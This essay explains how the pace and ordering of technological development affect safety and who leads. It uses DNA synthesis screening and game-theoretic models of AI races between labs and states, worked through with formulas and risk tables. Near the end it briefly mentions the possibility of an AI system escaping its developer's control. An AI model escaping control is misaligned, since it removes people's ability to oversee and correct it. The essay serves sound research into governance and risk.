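# How the Speed and Order of Technological Development Affect Safety and Leadership

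## What speed, order and lead mean

The speed at which a technology develops, and the order in which its parts arrive, can affect how safely people use it and who controls it. Economists, historians and researchers on catastrophic risk have studied whether rivals who rush take fewer precautions, whether fast or uneven progress changes who leads, and whether early decisions become too hard to reverse. Much of the recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but the claims apply to other technologies too, and most of the cases whose outcomes are known involve older ones.

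DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, is a simple case. Suppliers take orders online, and someone with the right strands could in principle build a virus. Screening, in which the supplier checks the sequence and the customer before shipping, reduces that danger, but synthesis arrived first. Researchers synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and American screening then grew out of what Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe as a progression of reactive steps. Synthesis firms formed a consortium for voluntary safeguards in 2009, according to the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which the trade magazine GEN printed. On November 5, 2026 the White House issued a policy with verification and penalties behind it. The policy takes full effect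 in October 2027 and binds only buyers who receive federal research money, a gap that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

### Three meanings of slower development

Given this history, someone who wishes that synthesis had come more slowly could want any of the three things named in the title of the forum essay *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*.

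Ordering is the sequence in which technologies arrive. A person who cares about ordering wants cheap benchtop DNA printers to arrive after good screening, whether that takes five years or fifty. The date matters to them only because a longer wait for the printers usually makes it more likely that the screening comes first.

Progress is gradual when it comes in many small steps. People then have more chances to notice a danger early, and more time to work on protection once they can see what the technology looks like and who will use it. A commenter on the essay suggested the example of gene drives, which are engineered genes that spread through a wild population. People may want a long time to watch how early releases behave.

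The further off a technology is, the more time there is to develop safeguards that nobody has listed in advance, such as norms, laws and institutions. The commenter's example was editing inherited human genes. Scientists such as Jennifer Doudna have asked for a society-wide conversation before anyone uses the technique. The essay's author considers this protection less targeted than developing technologies in a better order, but also less brittle, because it does not depend on one named safeguard arriving in time.

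Speed and order can change independently. A grant that finishes a screening system two years early improves the order without delaying anything. A delay can also leave the order as bad as it was. American screening was largely a reaction to synthesis, so if the poliovirus result had come in 2012 instead of 2002, screening software might well have come ten years later as well. Delay helps most when protective work proceeds on its own schedule, and much less when people start that work only after the danger appears.

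Delay can make progress more sudden. Suppose a government stops developers from building better AI systems while chipmakers keep making better chips. When the ban ends, developers can use all the accumulated hardware at once. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it by how quickly leading developers could raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to.

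In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a developer whose computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, it needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. If it stops for 12 months at the start, its research capacity doubles while it waits, and Gan's formula implies that the climb takes about 11 months instead of 18. The developer reaches the last milestone only about five months late, and people have less time at each level of capability along the way. Gan assumes that a given gain in capability carries the same risk at any speed, which people who worry about overhang doubt.

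History gives rather little support to the worry that an AI pause would end in a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event interrupted a trend and better inputs then let it catch up quickly. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 with the war and jumped after 1963, when drivers first used jet engines that had been developed for aircraft in the meantime. Even then, the record did not quite return to its old trend. The search is a weaker test than the number of graphs suggests, because a proper test needs a ban that ends completely while the inputs keep improving, and such bans are rare. Governments tend to extend bans or replace them with lasting rules, investors and skilled staff leave, and demand for the input may fall.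 The search therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI pause would lead to a sudden jump by default, but less reason to doubt that one would follow if the pause ended completely.

Public calls for slower development often mix these meanings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention has time to keep up, which is a request about ordering. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability. That hope is about how far away those models are, and a delay improves the ordering only if safety research does not slow down as well.

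### Terms

The frontier is the most advanced version of a technology that anyone has at a given time. A lead is how far the most advanced developer is ahead of the next. A race is a contest in which arriving first brings a large advantage, so each developer gains by going faster. Safety practice means the precautions a developer takes, such as testing, containment, delayed release or outside review.

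It matters whether one measures a lead in time or in capability. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind a leader. The follower advances by its own research, at speed *a*, and by picking up the leader's methods, which closes a fraction *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

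Catching up takes longer than the raw lead suggests because there is less to copy as the gap closes. When copying contributes four times as much to the follower's progress as its own research does, catching up takes about twice as long as the raw lead. In Gan's main scenario, which also lets research speed up over time, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. Gan then supposes that both sides pause for two years while their computing power keeps growing. The leader's lead in capability stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it by secretly restarting falls from 12 months to 5.7.

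The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a rate of 1 percent a month totals 0.12 over a year. The probability of disaster within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no disaster has happened earlier.

Some of this risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. This is state risk, and each further year in which people can buy unscreened DNA adds to it. Step risk comes once, with the move to a new level, as with the first release of a gene drive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in the book *Superintelligence*. As Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, notes, Toby Ord calls the same thing transition risk. Gan's risk model combines the two in one expression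 for the hazard rate:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state risk per month at the current level, *k* is the step risk per unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Because step risk accrues per unit of progress, total step risk depends on how far the technology advances, not how fast. With *S* fixed, halving the speed doubles the months of state risk and leaves total step risk unchanged. Slowing down reduces total risk only if safety knowledge grows enough in the extra months to outweigh the longer exposure.

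A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Gan's paper on agreements gives an example in which two countries can each pause or advance a dangerous technology. The payoffs are illustrative, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

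The leader does better by advancing whether the follower pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). The follower has the same payoffs, so both advance and get 1.0 each. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing its choice alone, but both would have preferred to pause together and get 2.5 each.

### Three causal claims

*Competition for speed reduces precautions.* NTI reports that the White House, in the preamble to the new American DNA policy, acknowledged that responsible suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. Screening costs money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. But developers also skip precautions out of ignorance. A supplier that screened nothing in 2001 may not have seen the danger, though a supplier could hardly claim that in 2026. Evidence for the claim should therefore show that developers who understood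 a precaution's purpose dropped it when competitive pressure rose, or resumed it when pressure fell.

*The pace and shape of progress affect who leads and by how much.* In Gan's scenario, progress accelerates so much that the last 3 of the 18 months cover half of the capability scale, while the first 3 cover about 4 percent by the same formula. A three-month lead is therefore small early on and very large near the end. The effect of pace on leads is hard to test on real developers because greater resources can produce both speed and a lead. A company with more money, staff and chips will tend to move faster and be further ahead, even if its speed did nothing to widen the gap. Resources also matter a great deal in Gan's model, where a follower with as much computing power as the leader makes up the six-month lag in 4.4 months instead of 12. A fair test compares developers with similar resources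 or finds a change of pace that resources did not cause.

*Early choices fix later paths.* Economists call it lock-in when an early choice persists because switching has become too costly. DNA screening may be approaching lock-in. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, observes that American market-access requirements could lead suppliers elsewhere to adopt screening without a treaty. If so, the standard the United States settles on could become the world's standard, including its weak points. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that screening gene-length orders is not enough, because laboratories have learned to assemble genomes from much shorter pieces. A standard may also persist because it is technically superior, so establishing lock-in requires showing that a rival was at least as good,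 or would have become so with the same investment, and that the cost of switching kept people from adopting it.

The ideas behind these claims come from separate fields. Economists built models of patent races, mostly from the 1970s onwards, to study how rivals spend on research when only the first inventor gets the patent. The economics of lock-in developed in the 1980s to explain why markets sometimes stay with an inferior technology. The interest in ordering owes most to Bostrom. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues credit him with the concept of differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and holding back risky ones.

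### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Game theory can show that, given certain payoffs, each rival gains by cutting precautions, and which change in the payoffs would remove that incentive, but it cannot establish that real developers face those payoffs. Models of timing have the same limit, though they are useful for finding out which unknown quantity a decision depends on. In Gan's work on risk ceilings, the decision depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. Nobody has measured this, and Gan presents the numbers as a scenario based on other people's judgments.

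Experiments come closest to isolating a cause. A researcher can randomly assign participants to a competitive or a relaxed setting and tell both groups the same things about the danger, so ignorance cannot explain a difference in how the groups behave. Experiments are less realistic, though, since a participant who risks a few dollars in an hour-long game, or a language model playing a government, may behave very differently from a company with billions at stake.

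Statistical studies cover many real developers, so they are better for judging the size of an effect. Their weakness is that hurried projects usually differ from unhurried ones in other ways too. The more convincing studies use accidents of timing, such as a deadline that falls on similar projects at different stages. Statistical studies also depend on what someone happened to record, and counts of product defects or reported injuries measure care only roughly.

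Histories of nuclear power, vaccines and biotechnology can show what people knew when they made a decision. For example, a memo may show that a manager knew about a danger because it records them overruling an engineer's warning to meet a deadline. A regression can't establish this. But there are few such cases, and historians tend to pick the ones that ended badly, so they are a poor guide to how often haste does harm.

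The record of AI companies up to December 2026 is useful because the companies compete intensely and discuss the risks openly. But outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish, and many rules, models and market conditions change within the same few months, so it is hard to tell which change led a company to add or drop a safeguard.

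## Models of rivals who trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. Later researchers have extended and disputed the model. Its mathematics is not specific to AI and applies to any race in which winning is worth a great deal and a careless winner can harm everyone.

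### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

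The maximum *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. If *µ* is 10, most gaps in capability are larger than 1, so a weak team can rarely win by being reckless. If *µ* is 0.1, recklessness can close any gap.

### Equilibrium when no team knows its capability

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then face the same choice, so they pick the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find the equilibrium value of *s*, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* while the others keep theirs at *s*.

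1. The team's score rises by *ε*. This changes the result only if the team was behind its best rival by less than *ε*, which happens with probability *ε*/*µ* however many rivals there are.
2. If the team wins instead of a rival, it gets *s* on average instead of *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore *ε* × *se*/*µ*.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of losing a payoff of 1. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

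In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least *en*, teams choose total safety and there is no disaster. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). More teams make the race more dangerous because of the third step. A team that wins one race in five seldom suffers from its own carelessness, but the benefit of neglecting safety does not shrink as teams are added.

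All the teams would prefer a safer race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a team's expected payoff as the winner's expected safety multiplied by 1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, each team chooses *s* = 0.4 and expects a payoff of 0.08. If all five chose total safety, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning and would expect 0.2. This is the same dilemma that the two countries face when choosing whether to pause or advance, except that it gets worse as more teams join.

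### Why more knowledge raises the risk

Now let each team know its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. It wins if all *n* − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/*µ*)^(*n*−1). Comparing gain and cost as before gives the condition *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line solves it:

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

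With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap *Δ* between the best two teams matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*, or total safety if the gap is larger than *e*.

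The formulas give the following risks of disaster when *µ* = 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The row for five teams at *e* = 1 helps explain why teams do worse when they know their own strength. Teams that do not know their capability all choose 0.4. A team that knows its capability chooses *x*/5, so even the strongest possible team, at *x* = 2, chooses only 0.4, and every other team chooses less. A weak team has little to lose by cutting precautions because it would seldom win otherwise, and strong teams do not take extra care to make up for it.

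When all capabilities are public, even strong teams cut precautions if a rival is close behind. This matters more as *µ* grows. Under private knowledge, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/*µⁿ*. Under public knowledge, the danger requires only that the top two teams be close, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/*µ*. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 10, the risk is about 1 percent under private knowledge and 10 percent under public knowledge.

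Armstrong and colleagues note two exceptions. First, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when *µ* and enmity (*e*) are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if they are private. Second, extra teams can reduce the risk under private knowledge if capability matters enough, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, but at *µ* = 1 it raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

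I would not read the result as a general case for secrecy, and the model gives no reason to.

The teams choose only once, at the same time, so none can respond to what it learns about a rival by slowing down. In games where firms can watch each other and change pace, such as the one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

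### Luck and second place

In the original model the highest score wins for certain. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. A state's performance *k* is still its capability minus its safety, but better performance now only improves its odds:

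probability that state 1 wins = exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.2 in performance wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then improves a state's odds of winning by more. Luck also changes how information affects the danger. With enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Under public knowledge, the danger comes mostly from close races. When luck plays a larger part, a small cut in safety no longer settles a close race, so both states quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. As in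 the original result, states that know nothing are never more dangerous than states that know only their own capability, and this holds at every value of *m*.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. For example, anthrax leaked from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people, although no one had won a race. When the loser's safety also matters, each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take fewer.

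One illustration of the model is the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a state will speed up if it believes it is behind. It is much weaker evidence that the state will take fewer precautions, since it can build more missiles without handling each one less carefully.

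Enmity measures how much a team loses by coming second. In all three versions of the original model, lower enmity reduces any risk of disaster. Anything that makes second place more attractive, such as an agreement by the winner to share its profits, therefore reduces that risk. Some writers doubt that the prize for being first is as large as governments assume. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest between the United States and China is not a race.

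Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model firms that decide when to deploy AI. A first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, but a firm may also wait so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself. Competition speeds up deployment if the first-mover advantage is larger than the benefit of waiting, and delays it if the advantage is smaller.

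### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In the original model, each new team brings its own capability, so adding teams also adds total effort. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, separate the number of teams from total effort. They study firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

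When the same industry-wide pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Mergers could therefore make the race safer without reducing the industry's resources.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, yet they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that this happens because a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that rivals will build AGI in any case, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and that one more entrant doesn't change this chance. If a catastrophe is worth −2 to a firm and a safe win is worth 1, winning the race is worth (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 2) = −0.2 on average, but staying out is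 worth −0.8. This could explain why company leaders call for regulation of a technology they are spending billions to build, since a firm would not gain by stopping alone but a rule that binds everyone could leave each firm better off.

Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources raise the risk of catastrophe when there are many firms, but can lower it when there are few, because developers spend part of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

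Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, similarly finds that having more labs strengthens the incentive to race. Gan instead holds safety effort fixed and lets labs choose how much computing power to put into capability research. Each lab gains by speeding up because it improves its odds of winning a commercial prize and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common limit on research when the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and for 44 percent when that risk is 25 percent.

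These shares are of limited use because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the modelled labs would race at an assumed speed. If labs have other reasons to hurry, the contest matters less. Gan also finds that labs would slow down if all of them published their capability findings at once. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams learn how strong their rivals are without becoming stronger themselves. In Gan's model, labs that publish everything share the capability itself, so none can get ahead.

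### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals cut precautions, making the technology safer for whoever builds it can fail as a remedy. Their model is a game in which two states gain knowledge and make new choices in each of many periods.

A state's knowledge has three levels, and in each period the state has some chance of moving up one. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the top level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger, which gives states a reason to wait.

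In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. If engineers reduce the risk of each use from 22 to 15 percent and the other settings stay the same, the rules of the game imply that the chance of the race ending in disaster rises from about 4 to about 16 percent, because the states now make attempts that they would otherwise have put off.

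Further safety improvements do reduce the risk, because the states are already deploying everything they have and cannot respond by deploying more. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, who would deploy the powerful version anyway, and more likely to backfire when danger is the main reason they hold back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have held back from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough while a large risk remains.

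The example assumes that the states reach the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several. If they were already in a worse one, they would be showing less restraint, so there would be less for better safety technology to reduce. The general pattern still holds when Stafford and colleagues add more players or let a disaster harm only the state that causes it.

Their other main result is that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, if enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a decent chance of winning. In the original model with public knowledge, a close race is the most dangerous kind. Under Stafford's conditions, a laggard that is well behind gambles on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The results differ because in Stafford's model the laggard can win without overtaking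 the leader, and states can wait for safer technology. A laggard that is too far behind to win even by gambling gives up, and the risk is then often at its lowest.

### When safety helps a product sell

Most of these models assume that safety slows a developer down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more cautiously that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors.

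But precautions can also make a product work, and customers pay for that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to drug makers, who compete hard to reach the market first but rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators reject poorly tested drugs, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when cheap, unchecked AI output floods a market, a company that can verify its output has a lasting advantage.

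A small change to the original model shows how much this matters. Let the score be *c* − *ks*, where *k* is the net cost of safety after counting the speed and sales that it brings. Lowering safety by *ε* now raises the score by only *kε*, so the equilibrium for teams that know no capabilities becomes

*s* = *µ*/(*ken*).

Halving *k* has the same effect as doubling *µ*, including under private and public knowledge. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the risks of disaster are as follows.

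| Net cost of safety, *k* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 0 or below | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The race can become much safer even if safety precautions still slow development somewhat. If rivals know each other's strength, though, a large risk remains even when precautions slow them only a little, because in a very close race any small gain in speed can decide the winner.

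The rules that protect drug buyers change other parts of the model. An approval process sets a minimum for *s*, and liability changes the payoffs. Suppose a winner that causes a disaster must pay *L*. For teams that know no capabilities, with *e* = 1, equilibrium safety becomes *µ*/*n* + *L*/(1 + *L*), up to a maximum of 1. In the race with five teams, a penalty as large as the prize (*L* = 1) raises safety from 0.4 to 0.9. But the penalty can be collected only if the company and a court survive the disaster, and Armstrong and colleagues had in mind a disaster that destroys everything of value.

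The value of *k* probably differs from one precaution to another. Customers notice when software gives wrong answers, so a company may earn back everything it spends on reliability. They have much more trouble judging whether a system could one day escape its developer's control, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that they may choose products for features and performance rather than safety. Stafford and colleagues similarly note that the weapon design that gives the greatest advantage may also reduce some shared dangers while making others worse. A company can therefore profit from most of its safety work and still have a reason to skimp on the precautions that matter most in these models, which are those against rare disasters that would mainly harm other people.

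## Models of rivals who can slow down together

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to its rivals. Developers in a real race make this choice repeatedly, and they can often see whether a rival has sped up or slowed down. A developer can then slow down on the condition that its rival does the same. Whether this restraint lasts depends on how long the race is, how dangerous it is to rush, and how soon each side notices that the other has sped up.

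### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares races that end soon with races that last a long time. Two developers compete over a series of rounds. In each round, a developer either pays for safety procedures or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. Every round brings some income, and whoever finishes the last round first wins a large prize. A developer that always skips safety has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It also earns nothing in any round in which inspectors catch it.

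The developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than working out the best strategy. Some are always careful, some are always careless, and others are careful in the first round and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two careful developers split the prize. Two careless ones also split it, *s* times sooner, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − *p*. Both are therefore better off being careful if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), which means

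*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Care does not necessarily spread under that condition, because a careless developer takes the whole prize when it meets a careful one. Against the two types of rival, a careful developer wins half a prize and nothing. A careless one wins a whole prize and half a prize, each multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). Care spreads only if 1/2 is greater than 3/2 × *s*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

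If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk of a setback is between them, developers skip safety even though they would all be better off if everyone were careful, so a safety rule helps. Above 78 percent, they are careful without a rule. Below 33 percent, they all gain more from the extra speed than they lose from the risk, so a rule makes them worse off. Adding more developers widens the range in which a rule helps, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer who wins.

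In a long race, the final prize is far off and the income from each round matters more, so careful developers and those who copy their rival's last move do better. When the risk of a setback is 60 percent, careless developers take over the population in a short race but nearly disappear in a long one.

A long race can produce too much caution, by the model's standard. In the main example, each round brings 4 units of income to share, and safety costs each developer 1. Two careful developers therefore earn 1 each per round. Without inspections, two careless developers earn 2 × (1 − *p*) each, which is more than 1 whenever the risk *p* is below 50 percent. Yet cautious strategies can prevail even when *p* is somewhat below 50 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that in a long race, a regulator should sometimes encourage risk-taking and inspect less.

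That advice depends on whose losses are counted. The model defines welfare as the developers' average payoff, and a setback hurts the careless developer and, in an extension, the other racers. If setbacks also hurt the public, carelessness would be worth the risk in fewer cases. A regulator would also have to know which kind of race it faces, but experts' forecasts of how long AI development will take differ widely.

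### Stopping where a rival can see it

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how far two firms take a dangerous technology before they stop, whereas Han's developers can only be careful or careless. Both firms advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

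Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's future profits by 3 percent if its rival stayed where it was. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the firm gains by continuing. Once the hazard passes 3 percent, the firm would rather stop if its rival does too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows the other is rational, the race never goes past this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival will have nothing more to gain from going on.

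They also prove that the firms go at least as far as either firm would if its rival had no advanced technology. The two limits coincide when a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits without changing the percentage the firm gains from its own next step. In that case, competition between well-informed firms does not increase the danger.

Slow detection can undo this result. If firms learn of a rival's stop only after a long delay, the firm that stops first falls behind for a long time while the danger continues. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. With faster detection, both eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, so it waits for proof that the other has stopped. The frontier therefore overshoots, and as the average delay shrinks, the overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

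Trust matters too, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. In a version where the firms would be willing to stop at once, low trust always leads to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race forever, and with high trust, two rational firms very rarely race forever. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof and so neither wants to stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

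### Keeping pace with safety research

A firm that stops forever gives up all later progress, which is more than most advocates of slower development want. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm goes above it, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and this risk may grow the further that firm is above the threshold.

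A firm with capability *A*₁ facing a rival with capability *A*₂ earns profits at the rate

exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂).

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance at speed *g*. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader decides how far to go before it waits.

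The equilibria depend on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. Suppose, for example, that racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 percent a year, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed.

| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
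| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff compares both firms racing with both pacing. Racing gives them an extra half-year of progress each year, and each gains 10 percent from a full year of joint progress, so the benefit is 5 percent a year. If the hazard is below that, the firms prefer racing. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race anyway. If the leader slows down, it alone gives up the extra half-year of progress and loses 10 percent a year, so it slows down only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and the same cutoffs apply.

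Between the cutoffs, the firms have a coordination problem. With a hazard of 8 percent and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, each firm is worth 4.0 years of its current profits if both pace, and about 3.6 if both race. Both prefer mutual pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. One way to sustain it is the threat that if either firm ever races, both will race forever after.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms have no such problem because they prefer to race. But the public could lose far more from a race than the firms do, because a disaster costs the firms only their profits in this model. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted losses to society.

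Timing also matters because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, and the firms give up growth while they wait. With the numbers above, two evenly matched firms would pause for at most about a year to let safety catch up, and would keep racing if safety needed longer. Companies that would have agreed early on to develop no faster than safety research may therefore refuse to wait once they are far ahead of it.

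### Why faster safety research may not end the race

A faster rise in the safety threshold has two opposing effects. It makes racing less dangerous, because firms do not get as far above the threshold. It also makes racing less profitable compared with pacing, because pacing firms advance almost as quickly as racing ones. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under their assumptions, the second effect is at least as strong as the first, so faster safety progress favours pacing.

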